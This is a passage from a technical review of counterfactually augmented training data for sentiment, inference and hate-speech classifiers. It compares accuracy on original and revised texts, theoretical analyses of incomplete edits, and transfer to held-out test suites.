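| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 / 55.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 88.7 / 79.5 |
| BERT | 87.4 / 82.2 | 80.4 / 90.8 | 90.2 / 86.1 | 88.5 / 95.1 | 93.2 / 88.3 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

The size-matched comparison trains each model on either 3,400 original reviews or a mixture of 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions. With the mixture, every model did much better on revised reviews. On original reviews, three models did slightly better, while the SVM and BERT did slightly worse. Even after training on 19,000 originals, BERT scored only 88.3% on revised reviews, compared with 95.1% after training on the mixture of 3,400.

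Training on revised reviews alone is no better than training on original reviews alone. An SVM trained only on revisions scored 58.3% on original reviews. The workers reversed each review's sentiment but usually left the genre unchanged, so if "horror" appears more often in negative originals, it appears more often in positive revisions. A model trained on either set alone therefore learns that set's shortcut, and the two shortcuts cancel only when the sets are combined.

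### Points and shares of errors

In percentage points, the SVM gained almost four times as much as BERT on revised reviews. But BERT started at 86.1% and could not have gained more than 13.9 points. The share of errors that the new training removes takes the starting point into account. If accuracy rises from $a_0$ to $a_1$ percent, this share is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{100 - a_0}.$$

For BERT it is 9.0/13.9, or 65%, and for the SVM it is 33.0/45.7, or 72%.

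| Model | Revised reviews: change in points | Revised reviews: change in errors | Original reviews: change in points | Original reviews: change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | +33.0 | −72% | −1.4 | +9% |
| Naive Bayes | +43.0 | −83% | +3.7 | −21% |
| ELMo | +30.9 | −79% | +2.6 | −15% |
| Bi-LSTM | +32.4 | −80% | +1.1 | −6% |
| BERT | +9.0 | −65% | −1.7 | +17% |

On the 488 revised reviews, the SVM went from about 223 mistakes to 62 and BERT from 68 to 24. Someone deciding whether to pay for revisions needs the gain in percentage points, because it shows how many more reviews the model will get right. The share of errors removed is better for judging whether the method works less well on a pretrained model. By that measure, BERT benefited only a little less than the SVM, and its gain in points was small mainly because it had fewer mistakes to correct.

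A fair comparison uses the same measure for both test sets. Reporting 65% fewer errors on revised reviews alongside a 1.7-point drop in accuracy on original ones makes the trade look better than it is, since BERT's errors on original reviews rose by 17%, from about 48 to 56.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the mix of reviews the model will classify. Suppose a share $p$ of them resemble the revised reviews and the rest resemble the originals. BERT has a net gain if $9.0p > 1.7(1-p)$, or when $p$ exceeds about 16%. For the SVM, the threshold is about 4%.

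The two accuracies only put limits on the contrast consistency. For the SVM, it was at most 54.3% with unedited training and at least 71.0% with the mixture, so it must have risen. For BERT, it was between 76.3% and 86.1% with unedited training and between 83.6% and 88.5% with the mixture. These ranges overlap, so the published figures make an improvement likely but do not prove it.

### Diluting the revisions

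Adding the 1,700 revisions to 19,000 original reviews gives a training set that is only 8% revisions. BERT's accuracy on revised reviews still rose from 88.3% to 93.9%, and its accuracy on the originals stayed at 93.2%. On revised reviews, the SVM reached only 76.2%, and naive Bayes remained below chance at 48.4%.

The differences probably come from how the models learn. In such a large set, the revisions barely change the word counts that naive Bayes depends on. An SVM fits all its weights together, and reviews it already classifies by a comfortable margin don't affect the fit. It would otherwise misclassify many of the revisions, so they have more influence than their number suggests. BERT learns a good deal about word meaning in pretraining, so it may need only a few examples to change how it uses a genre word.

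The best mixture depends on the model. Averaged over the two test sets, BERT scored 93.6% when trained on the large diluted set and 91.8% when trained on the small balanced one. The SVM did better with the balanced set, scoring 85.5% compared with 82.0% for the diluted set. A researcher with few revised reviews can add them to a large ordinary training set for BERT, but a bag-of-words classifier needs closer to equal numbers of original and revised reviews, or a higher weight on the revised ones.

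### What changed inside the linear models

The weights of the linear models show directly that some shortcuts weakened. When Kaushik and colleagues trained on either the original or the revised reviews alone, words such as "romantic", "life", "my" and "both" were among the strongest signs of one label, and "horror", "script", "minutes" and "your" were among the strongest signs of the other. In the original reviews, the first group went with positive sentiment and the second with negative. After training on the combined data, these words were no longer predictive.

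The method is supposed to remove the weight on "horror" and "romantic", since a film's genre does not determine whether a review is favourable. Kaushik and colleagues explain that workers never edited the words that lost their weight because those words had no bearing on the sentiment. This is too strong for at least one word on the list, "even", which is among the words workers most often removed from negative reviews and inserted into reviews they were making negative. Words like "minutes" and "effort" are also less clearly irrelevant than a genre, because they occur in complaints such as "I gave up after ten minutes". A bag-of-words model that counts them as negative in complaints must also count them as negative in praise, so when they lose their weight, the model may lose a little useful information along with the shortcut.

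BERT has no single weight for each word, so this check does not show what changed inside it.

### Adapting to the editors

The main objection to these results is that the same pool of workers wrote the training revisions and the revised test set. A model might have learned how these people edit reviews rather than how to ignore genres.

After training on the mixture, all five models did better on revised reviews than on originals, by between 3.6 points for the SVM and 10.5 for the Bi-LSTM. Dropping a shortcut should bring the two scores together, but it doesn't explain why the revised reviews should become easier than the originals. They seem to be easier once a model has trained on some. An SVM scored 91.2% on revised reviews after training on 1,700 revisions, but only 80.0% on originals after training on 1,700 originals. Workers often used the same plain words, inserting "great", "best"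 and "amazing" to make a review positive and "bad" to make it negative.

The revisions are also recognisable. BERT could tell them from original reviews 77.3% of the time, and Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, reached 79.6% with a convolutional classifier on top of a larger, frozen BERT. That classifier was right on 84.0% of negative reviews and 75.2% of positive ones. "Not" and "bad" were about equally common in original and revised reviews, but the classifier associated them with revisions because of the phrases around them. For example, one worker had changed "Highly, hugely recommended!" to "Highly, hugely not recommended!"

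A model could benefit from such traces by putting extra weight on the words that the editors favoured, or by recognising revised reviews and reversing the shortcut in them, treating "horror" as a good sign there and a bad sign elsewhere. A linear model can't do the second, because each word has the same weight in every review. The SVM's 33-point gain must therefore come from better weights, though some of these may suit the editors' vocabulary in particular.

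Schmaltz tried to measure how much of the gain depends on seeing both versions of a review. One training set paired 1,700 revisions with their originals. Another kept the revisions but replaced their originals with 1,700 unrelated original reviews, so the model saw the editors' language without any matched pairs. The third test set in the table contains Gardner and colleagues' edits of the same test reviews, which they made for their contrast set.

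| Training reviews | Original | Revised by crowdworkers | Edited by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 92.8 | 88.7 | 82.4 |
| 1,700 revised, with their originals | 90.6 | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| 1,700 revised, with unrelated originals | 89.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 |
| 19,000 original | 93.0 | 87.9 | 81.4 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 93.0 | 94.3 | 90.0 |
| The same, without the originals of the revised reviews | 93.0 | 90.2 | 88.1 |

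In the small training set, the unmatched revisions produced 7.0 of the 7.8 points gained on the crowdworkers' revisions. The remaining 0.8 points amount to about four reviews. Schmaltz concludes that much of the improvement comes from the particular language of the revisions.

This does not follow, because unmatched revisions also weaken shortcuts. If "horror" occurs in 102 negative and 68 positive originals, like "free" in the earlier example, it occurs in 68 negative and 102 positive revisions. Another random 1,700 originals would have about the same counts as the first, so combining them with the revisions gives about 170 negative and 170 positive reviews containing the word, as matched pairs would. The experiment shows that matching matters little when the set is balanced anyway, but it can't show how much of the 7.0 points comes from that balance and how much from the editors' style.

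The larger training set is more informative. With it, the revisions gained 6.4 points when their originals were included and only 2.3 when they were not. Both versions of the set contain the same revisions and have nearly the same overall word counts, so neither style nor word counts can explain the difference. Most likely, the model learns from seeing two almost identical reviews with opposite labels. On the researchers' edits the difference was smaller, with gains of 8.6 points with the originals and 6.7 without them.

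Those edits also test the models on the work of different editors. Accuracy on them rose from 82.4% to 93.0% in the small set, so the models had not merely adapted to the crowdworkers, though they may have adapted to edited text in general. Schmaltz's classifier had learned to recognise revisions only from the crowdworkers' work, yet it distinguished the researchers' edits from original reviews 77.8% of the time. Reversing a review's sentiment with few changes is liable to produce odd sentences, such as one researcher's advice that readers "should go and avoid this film".

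Schmaltz also tested the models on unedited reviews, where they can't benefit from having learned the editors' style. The classifier scores each word's contribution to the prediction. Schmaltz compared the words it marked as positive with the words that workers had changed to make the same reviews negative, using F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight. On original reviews, the model trained on 3,400 originals scored 10.5, compared with 15.8 for the model trained with unmatched revisions and 20.1 for the one trained with matched revisions. Tuning the cut-off on 245 development reviews raised these scores to 26.2, 32.4 and 32.4. Both kinds of augmented model relied more on opinion words in ordinary reviews, although the workers' edits still determined which words counted as correct.

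In a cleaner control, the same workers would make small edits that keep the sentiment. Training on these edits would expose a model to the workers' style without reversing the link between any shortcut and a sentiment label.

### Training on other editors' revisions

Later experiments used edits written by language models for training and the crowdworkers' revisions for testing. If the gain came mainly from adapting to the workers' style, these edits should help much less than human ones.

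Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on Kaushik and colleagues' data and averaged three runs. Their own method used GPT-4o-mini to write counterfactual examples. They also copied each review with a placeholder in place of some words from word classes that hardly affected accuracy. A contrastive loss then moved the model's representation of each review towards the copy and away from the counterfactual. CORE, an earlier method, combines GPT-3 with a search for useful example texts. EDA keeps the label and makes random changes such as swapping or deleting words, while AugGPT rephrases the text.

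| Training method | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.1 | 92.3 |
| AugGPT, same label | 93.4 | 91.5 |
| EDA, same label | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| Human revisions | 93.2 | 95.5 |
| CORE, reversed label | 91.7 | 95.2 |
| SALAD, reversed label and masked copies | 93.8 | 95.9 |

The model-written edits worked about as well as the human revisions on the revised test set. This is good evidence against the narrow objection that models adapt to these particular workers, but it doesn't rule out a broader similarity among all minimally edited reviews. SALAD's result also includes the effect of its extra loss, whose weight Bae and colleagues tuned separately for each data set.

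The gains are smaller than in the early experiments. Training on human revisions raised accuracy on revised reviews by 3.2 points, which removes 41% of the errors. EDA raised accuracy by 1.4 points without reversing any labels, so some of the improvement may come from more varied text. But AugGPT lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so extra text does not always help.

In the *iFlip* experiments, Wang and colleagues reported much larger gains on IMDb. Adding human revisions to the training data raised scores from 77.9% to 92.7% on original reviews and from 50.1% to 91.3% on human revisions. Much of this gain must have little to do with shortcuts. The baseline trained only on the originals, so the augmented model had twice as much data. The baseline was also unusually weak, scoring at chance on revised reviews, while Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 82.2% on them after training on 1,700 originals.

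Comparing editors within the same experiments is more useful. When Llama 3.3-70B wrote the edits, all six versions of the method scored between 90.7% and 91.2% on human revisions, almost the same as training on human revisions. The smaller OLMo2-7B was less reliable. Its edits led to 90.3% when the feedback was word-importance scores from the SHAP method, but only 72.0% when the feedback was written comments. On original reviews, these two classifiers scored 91.3% and 90.7%, so the original test set alone would not have revealed the 18-point gap.

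Accuracy on edited text may not improve even when accuracy on the original test set does. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 500 SST-2 texts and model-written edits of them, then tested it on held-out edits labelled by people. Accuracy on the held-out edits rose from 51.6% to between 52.3% and 60.0%, depending on the editor and on the model that labelled the training edits. The test used only 45 selected edits, but poor training edits may also have limited the gain, since people judged that many of the edits in this study had not reversed the sentiment.

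### The cost on the original test set

Adding revised reviews to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on original reviews, but by less than adding the same number of original reviews. BERT scored 87.4% after training on 1,700 original reviews, 88.5% with 1,700 revised reviews added, and 90.2% with 1,700 more originals added instead. Without that last, size-matched baseline, the results would have shown only the gain from adding revisions and not the shortfall relative to adding originals.

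The 1.7-point loss amounts to about eight reviews, well within sampling error. But Schmaltz found a loss of 2.2 points with matched revisions, and Bae and colleagues found one of 1.0. Qiu and colleagues, who gave their baselines the same amount of training data and averaged ten runs for sentiment, also report that models trained on the revisions do worse on data from the original source. Training on revisions therefore probably makes pretrained encoders slightly worse on original reviews, although these studies all use Kaushik and colleagues' revisions and so aren't fully independent.

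Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the loss may come from giving up shortcuts that still work on the original test set. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that the revisions shift the training data away from ordinary reviews. The second explanation fits BERT better. Kaushik and colleagues trained models on reviews without the passages that workers had edited, and tested them on whole reviews. The SVM, naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM scored between 57.8% and 60.2%, so the remaining text carries some information about the label. BERT scored 49.2%, which suggests that ignoring that text would barely hurt its performance.

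BERT also no longer lost accuracy on original reviews when it was trained on many of them. With 19,000 original reviews, it scored 93.2% whether or not the revised reviews were added, even though adding them removed almost half of its errors on revised text. Schmaltz's model likewise stayed at 93.0%. If BERT had needed the shortcuts to classify original reviews, its accuracy on those reviews should have fallen as it stopped using the shortcuts.

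Training on poor edits can lower accuracy on original reviews far more than training on human revisions. CORE's edits lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on these reviews by 2.4 points, while human revisions lowered it by 1.0. In the *iFlip* experiments, edits that OLMo2-7B made with an older, single-attempt method lowered accuracy on original reviews from 77.9% to 61.4% but raised it on human revisions from 50.1% to 70.8%.

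## Transfer to probes that the training did not cover

Revised reviews test a model on new examples of a type of edit it was trained on. A held-out probe uses a type of example that was not in the training data, so a better score on it is stronger evidence that the model has learned something general about sentiment.

### Holding out parts of a test suite

The most direct evidence on sentiment comes from Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), who trained BERT on some CheckList tests and tested it on others in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*. They group the tests at three levels. A functionality is one narrow behaviour, such as treating a negated positive statement as negative. A class collects related functionalities, such as all those involving negation. The third level is the test type, which can be fixed-label, invariance or direction.

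Luz de Araujo and Roth left out one functionality at a time, trained a model on the rest of the suite, and tested it on the missing functionality. They did the same with whole classes and test types. For comparison, they tested models on new cases of functionalities that the training had covered, which they call "seen".

They tried three training schedules. The first fine-tunes BERT on SST-2, then on the suite alone. The second fine-tunes it on a mixture of the two from the start. The third fine-tunes it on SST-2, then on the mixture.

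They summarise each result as the harmonic mean of the SST-2 accuracy $s_{\text{SST-2}}$ and the pass rate $s_{\text{suite}}$, which is the share of tests passed, averaged over functionalities:

$$G = \frac{2\, s_{\text{suite}}\, s_{\text{SST-2}}}{s_{\text{suite}} + s_{\text{SST-2}}}.$$

Ordinary BERT had an accuracy of 91.7% and a $G$ of 72.9, which implies that it passed 60.5% of the tests. With the two data sets mixed from the start, $G$ was 94.2 for seen functionalities, 91.0 for held-out functionalities, 80.1 for held-out classes and 71.8 for held-out test types. The table gives the pass rates implied by these scores and by those for the other schedules. All figures are percentages.

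| Training | SST-2 accuracy | Seen functionalities | Functionality held out | Class held out | Test type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 only | 91.7 | – | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| SST-2, then suite | 82.3 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 79.6 | 55.0 |
| SST-2 and suite mixed | 91.3 | 97.2 | 90.7 | 71.3 | 59.2 |
| SST-2, then mixture | 90.8 | 97.2 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 59.5 |

Mixing the data from the start raised the pass rate by 36.7 points on functionalities seen in training. About four-fifths of this gain remained when the tested functionality was left out of training, but less than a third remained when its whole class was left out. When a test type was left out, the model did slightly worse than ordinary BERT.

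A single held-out functionality is a fairly easy probe, because the training still includes closely related ones. A model trained without negated positive statements may still have been trained on thousands of other negations built from similar templates. Even the 11-point gain on held-out classes may come partly from familiarity with the suite's topics and labels. Many of the suite's tests use tweets about airlines, while SST-2 contains film reviews, and the correct answer to some tests is neutral, a label that SST-2 doesn't have. Training on almost any part of the suite could help a model adapt to both differences.

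Training on the suite alone produced the best pass rate on held-out classes, 79.6%, but lowered SST-2 accuracy by 9.4 points, which is 41 more mistakes on the 436 test sentences. This trade-off is barely visible in the $G$ scores for held-out classes, which are 81.0 for the suite alone and 80.1 for the mixture.

Luz de Araujo and Roth avoided some of the loss by tripling the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When they fine-tuned on SST-2 and then on the mixture, the extra dropout raised the pass rate on held-out classes from 72.0% to 81.5% and left SST-2 accuracy almost unchanged at 90.6%. When they updated only the model's final layer, accuracy stayed at 92.2%, but the pass rate on held-out classes was 60.3%, no better than before, so the transfer seems to require changes deeper in the model.

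### Passing the tests without learning the task

Held-out test types are the hardest case partly because invariance and direction tests do not specify a correct label. To train on an invariance test, Luz de Araujo and Roth compare the model's probabilities for the original text, $\hat{y}_0$, with those for the changed text, $\hat{y}_i$:

$$\ell(\hat{y}_0, \hat{y}_i) = -\sum_k \hat{y}_0[k]\, \log \hat{y}_i[k],$$

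where $k$ runs over the labels. If the model gives both texts a 60% probability of being positive, the loss is 0.67. If it gives both a probability of 100%, the loss is zero, even if both texts are scathing. A model that calls everything positive with full confidence therefore has nothing more to learn from these tests. It passes the direction tests too, because its probabilities never move.

BERT did learn this solution. After fine-tuning on SST-2 and then on invariance and direction tests alone, it labelled 95.2% of the SST-2 test sentences negative, although only 47.3% were, so its accuracy was at most about 52%. On the suite's fixed-label tests, it labelled only 0.3% negative, although the correct share was 43.4%.

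The damage was greater in reading comprehension, where the model has to extract an answer from a passage. Training on the suite alone reduced the share of exactly correct benchmark answers from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models satisfied the invariance tests by answering with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing, while scoring almost perfectly on the fixed-label tests. When Luz de Araujo and Roth mixed in benchmark data from the start, 85.5% of benchmark answers were exactly correct.

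The mixture has to contain enough benchmark data. Luz de Araujo and Roth also tried invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding patterns that hold across several training environments. They treated each functionality as an environment and SST-2 as one more. When they used this method with data mixed from the start, SST-2 accuracy fell to 57.1%, probably because the model saw too few ordinary reviews.

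The direction tests are also weak because ordinary BERT's average confidence on the suite was 0.97, so it could hardly fail a test that only requires its confidence not to rise. The model also learns very little from training on such a test, since the loss is near zero from the start. Luz de Araujo and Roth add that confidence is a poor proxy for strength of sentiment, because a model can be unsure about a review that is strongly worded but ambiguous.

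### How incomplete edits hide genuine features

Counterfactual examples come with labels, so training on them is less likely to produce a model that always gives the same answer. But the edits may cover only some of the words that express the sentiment. Joshi and He (2021) analyse this risk with a linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*.

Each text has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, a set of genuine features $x_g$ and a set of shortcut features $x_s$. In the training data, both follow the label:

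$$x_g \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_g, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I).$$

Each feature is the label times some strength, plus random noise of variance 1. Joshi and He set the lengths of $\mu_g$ and $\mu_s$ to 1, so the shortcut is as informative as all the genuine features together. Fitting the labels by least squares gives the genuine features weights of $\mu_g/3$ and the shortcut features weights of $\mu_s/3$.

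An ideal editor changes all the genuine features to the values they would have under the opposite label and leaves the shortcut unchanged. In the combined data, the shortcut no longer predicts the label, so least squares gives the robust classifier, with weights of $\mu_g/2$ on the genuine features and 0 on the shortcut.

If the editor changes only some of the genuine features, $x_1$, and leaves the others, $x_2$, the unedited features are indistinguishable from the shortcut in training, and the model gives both a weight of zero. The edited features have weights of $\mu_1/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the squared length of the edited part of $\mu_g$.

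Joshi and He measure a model's error as the average squared difference between its score and the robust classifier's, on test data where the shortcut is pure noise. Without augmentation the error is 1/6. With incomplete edits it is

$$\frac12 + \frac{a}{1+a} - \frac{2a}{1+a} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

Without augmentation, the error is 0.167. With augmentation, it almost doubles to 0.30 if the edits cover a quarter of the squared strength ($a = 0.25$), and falls by two-thirds to 0.056 if they cover four-fifths ($a = 0.8$). The errors with and without augmentation are equal at $a = 1/2$, so in this model augmentation increases the error when the edits cover less than half of the squared strength.

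Joshi and He give a threshold of 0.767 instead. The proof in their appendix omits a term for the correlation between edited and unedited genuine features, which arises because both follow the label. This omission changes the last term on the left from $2a/(1+a)$ to $a$. Their qualitative conclusion still holds, but for values of $a$ between 0.5 and 0.767, their threshold wrongly implies that augmentation would hurt rather than help.

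A separate calculation supports the lower figure. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a different linear classifier and measure the angle between its weights and those of the robust classifier. With the same strengths, their formula gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$ without augmentation and $\sqrt{a}$ with incomplete edits, so the two are again equal when $a = 1/2$. They call the model's neglect of the unedited features "myopia".

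The linear model also shows why different tests can give conflicting results for the same augmentation. The next table gives each classifier's percentage accuracy when it classifies by the sign of its score.

| Classifier | Shortcut works as in training | Shortcut is noise | Shortcut points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 92.1 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Edits cover $a = 0.25$ | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
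| Edits cover $a = 0.8$ | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Edits cover everything | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

The classifier trained with the poorest edits gains 19 points when the shortcut is reversed but loses 7 when the shortcut is uninformative. A model can therefore improve greatly on a test that reverses the shortcut and still get worse on other probes.

The threshold also depends on how strong the shortcut is. If its squared strength is $s$ instead of 1, the threshold in Fan and colleagues' formula is $1/(1+s)$. For a shortcut with $s = 0.25$, the edits have to cover 80% of the genuine strength before augmentation helps. Removing a weak shortcut brings little benefit, so neglecting a smaller share of the genuine features is enough to outweigh it.

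Qiu and colleagues designed their contrastive loss to counter this neglect. The ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ can become small once the model relies on a few features, whereas the contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$ depends on distances between whole internal vectors. They minimise $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{CL} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, where $\lambda$ weights the two losses.

### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

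Joshi and He looked for the same effect in real data, on inference and question answering rather than sentiment. For inference they used SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They sorted Kaushik and colleagues' human edits of SNLI by type, such as replacing a word, inserting words or changing a number. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a baseline trained on 1,400 unedited examples.

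Each cell below gives two accuracies, in percent. The first is from the main experiment, which used one sample of training data and five random seeds. The second is the average over five different training samples, which Joshi and He report in their appendix.

| Training data | Word replacement tests | Insertion tests | Number tests | Negation tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 71.4 | 74.4 / 69.1 | 69.3 / 66.8 |
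| Word replacements | 79.7 / 81.8 | 68.6 / 74.0 | 69.9 / 72.4 | 66.0 / 68.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 / 71.1 | 79.3 / 79.0 | 66.3 / 68.2 | 55.0 / 57.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 / 77.2 | 76.4 / 76.6 | 71.3 / 70.8 | 66.8 / 67.3 |

Models trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but 67.8% on word replacements, 7.4 points below the baseline. They did even worse on negation, though that result is imprecise because the test had only 80 examples. The losses on word replacements and negation persisted across the five samples.

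The results for word replacements are less stable. Training on them lowered accuracy on insertions, numbers and negation in the main experiment, but raised average accuracy on all three across the five samples. The sample in the main experiment seems to have been unusually good for the baseline and unusually bad for word replacements, so the drop in accuracy may be due to chance in sampling.

Training on one type of edit transfers better to types that resemble it. Training on phrase replacement, a broad category that overlaps with several others, transferred fairly well. Training on insertions raised accuracy on deletions from 65.8% to 69.8% in the main experiment. This makes sense because reversing an insertion gives a deletion, and the training data include both versions of each text.

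In question answering, transfer was often positive. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 training examples with edits of one type. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on every type of edit they tested, including number changes (61.0% to 70.8%) and insertions (57.1% to 66.8%). Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9%, but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on word and phrase replacements.

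The large share of ordinary examples may have protected the BoolQ models. When Joshi and He repeated the inference experiment with 7,000 examples, only a tenth of them edited, training on insertions no longer hurt performance on word replacements (80.4%, compared with 79.9% for the baseline). The gain on insertions also almost disappeared (78.9%, compared with 78.1%). Luz de Araujo and Roth's mixtures kept much more of their gain, perhaps because the test suite made up a much larger share of the training data.

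Training on more types of edits helps even without more data. Joshi and He kept their natural language inference training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time. As the number of types grew, accuracy rose on MNLI, an inference data set drawn from other kinds of text.

Better pretraining reduces the benefit of counterfactual edits. After training on SNLI edits of all types, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI, against 59.7% for a baseline of the same size, a difference within the variation between seeds. RoBERTa's score fell from 73.8% for the baseline to 70.0% with the edits. Joshi and He suggest that the stronger model can already learn most of the useful features from ordinary SNLI examples, so the edits add less. A year earlier, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had reported the result stated in their paper's title, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better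 Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*.

### When the added examples create a shortcut

Edits can also strengthen a shortcut that was already in the data. In SNLI, sentences with "no" or "not" are contradictions more often than they should be, because their writers often negated a sentence to contradict it. Workers who edited the examples did the same, and Joshi and He found that this raised the share of contradictions among negated sentences.

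On MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the baseline model's accuracy was 63.3%, and the accuracy of models trained on the edits was 55.7%. On artificial examples with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" added, the figures were 57.5% and 49.6% respectively. The trained models did worse on this held-out probe because the training had reinforced the fault it was meant to correct.

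Training on template tests carries the same danger. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe two functionalities in their paraphrase-detection tests that look almost identical. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" keeps its meaning when the names are exchanged, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. If the training includes only the first kind, the model may learn that exchanging names never matters and fail the second kind completely. It can then do better when training omits the whole class of functionalities they belong to than when it omits only one of the two. A sentiment model could fail similarly if its training included "The food was not good" but "The food was not bad" appeared only in testing.

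An earlier study of hate speech shows such a shortcut affecting performance on ordinary text. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on labelled tweets and then on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 tests covering 29 functionalities in 11 classes. Accuracy rose significantly on held-out functionalities and on tests about held-out groups of people. It fell slightly on held-out classes, but not significantly. Macro F1 on the original tweets fell significantly.

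HateCheck includes hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, a common trick for evading moderation, but no harmless sentences written that way. One of the tweets was a plea for a scholarship with its letters spaced out. The model gave it a 98.5% probability of being harmless before training on the suite and only 1.4% afterwards. The training did help with a tweet calling men disgusting, which is labelled hateful in the data. The model's probability for that label rose from 21% to 98%, although HateCheck has no tests about men.

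A model can also make mistakes by relying on a genuine feature without regard to context. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained models to detect sexism and hate speech, with and without counterfactual examples, and tested them on posts that mention gender or identity. For sexism, BERT's macro F1 on such tweets rose from 0.57 to 0.65 with the counterfactual examples, but the share of harmless tweets it flagged rose from 16% to 37%. Many of the edits had made a sexist sentence harmless by replacing a gendered word, which teaches the model to treat the word itself as a sign of sexism.

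For hate speech, by contrast, counterfactual training reduced the share of harmless HateCheck tests that BERT flagged as hateful from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues think this is because more than half of the edits in the training data changed emotional words, so the model also learned to recognise sentences that praise a minority. Training on a mixture of edit types gave fewer false alarms than training on edits of identity words alone, without lowering F1.

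### New examples from the same generator

Some claims of generalisation rest on probes that are new only because the model has not seen those particular examples. Two studies from 2025 fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a pretrained encoder with 14 million parameters, on contrast sets for SNLI.

Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, used a rule-based program to produce 14,363 edited examples, trained on a fifth of them and tested on the rest. Accuracy on the contrast set rose from 74.9% to 90.7%, with most of the gain coming from the first 1,500 examples, while accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set fell slightly, from 89.8% to 89.3%. However, the same program generated both the training and test edits, so the result is comparable to those for seen functionalities in the sentiment experiment, where large gains were also easy to get.

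Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, comes somewhat closer to testing on a held-out probe. Lin added 3,000 edits written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to SNLI's 550,000 ordinary training examples, with 500 edits for each of the six ways to change one of the three labels into another. Accuracy on these 3,000 edits rose from 83.2% to 90.6%, but that gain includes any effect of memorisation. On a second set of 3,000 edits, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.9%.

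The smaller gain is still much larger than chance would explain for this pair of models. On the second set, the retrained model corrected 141 of the baseline's mistakes and made 52 new ones, a net gain of 3.0 points with a margin of error of about 0.9. The gain came from edits that make up only 0.5% of the training data. But a language model wrote both sets to produce the same six label changes, so the second set mostly tests new examples of the same kinds of change.

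The ordinary SNLI score went from 89.0% to 89.1%, but this is weak evidence about whether the training did harm, because Lin built the training edits from 1,500 items in the SNLI test set. The retrained model had therefore already seen the first sentence of many test pairs.

### How much of this applies to sentiment

Incomplete edits should be a smaller problem for sentiment than for inference. Fan and colleagues argue that a review contains relatively few kinds of genuine feature, so editors are likely to change most of them. In inference, changing one noun, verb or number can reverse the answer without changing any of the other genuine features.

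Counts of the human edits support this. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) used word lists to classify Kaushik and colleagues' revisions of IMDb reviews. Of these revisions, 98% changed an emotional or evaluative word, 75% changed a negation and 39% changed a hedge such as "somewhat". The categories overlap because the reviews are long and workers usually made several edits.

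A model learns to ignore a genuine sentiment word only if editors leave it in place in nearly every review. Suppose "fantastic" occurs in 100 positive reviews and editors remove it from 70 of them. The word then appears in 100 positive originals and 30 negative revisions, so it still clearly predicts a positive label, though less strongly than in the originals alone. The risk is greater for expressions that editors almost never change, perhaps because they are subtle or because nearby praise or criticism is easier to edit. Programs that substitute antonyms from a short word list leave many more such expressions unchanged.

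Training that covers sentiment words does not guarantee better results on other kinds of probe. Sen and colleagues trained BERT either on original IMDb reviews or on a set of the same size that was half originals and half revisions. They then changed the original test reviews in two ways that should keep the sentiment, replacing words with synonyms or names with other names. The table gives macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for positive and negative reviews.

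| Test reviews | Trained on originals | Trained on originals and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Names replaced | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The model trained on revisions did worse on both probes, but it started from a lower score. Synonyms lowered its score by 4 points and the other model's by 6, a difference too small to mean much on a test set of this size. Sen and colleagues conclude that counterfactual training neither helps nor hinders on such changes, which is unsurprising because the revisions all reverse the sentiment.

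The name test could show little improvement because replacing names lowered each model's score by only about 1 point. Either the models hardly relied on names, or the replacements were no more misleading than the originals. A better test of whether counterfactual training weakens this shortcut would insert names known to favour the wrong label, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with their planted actors.

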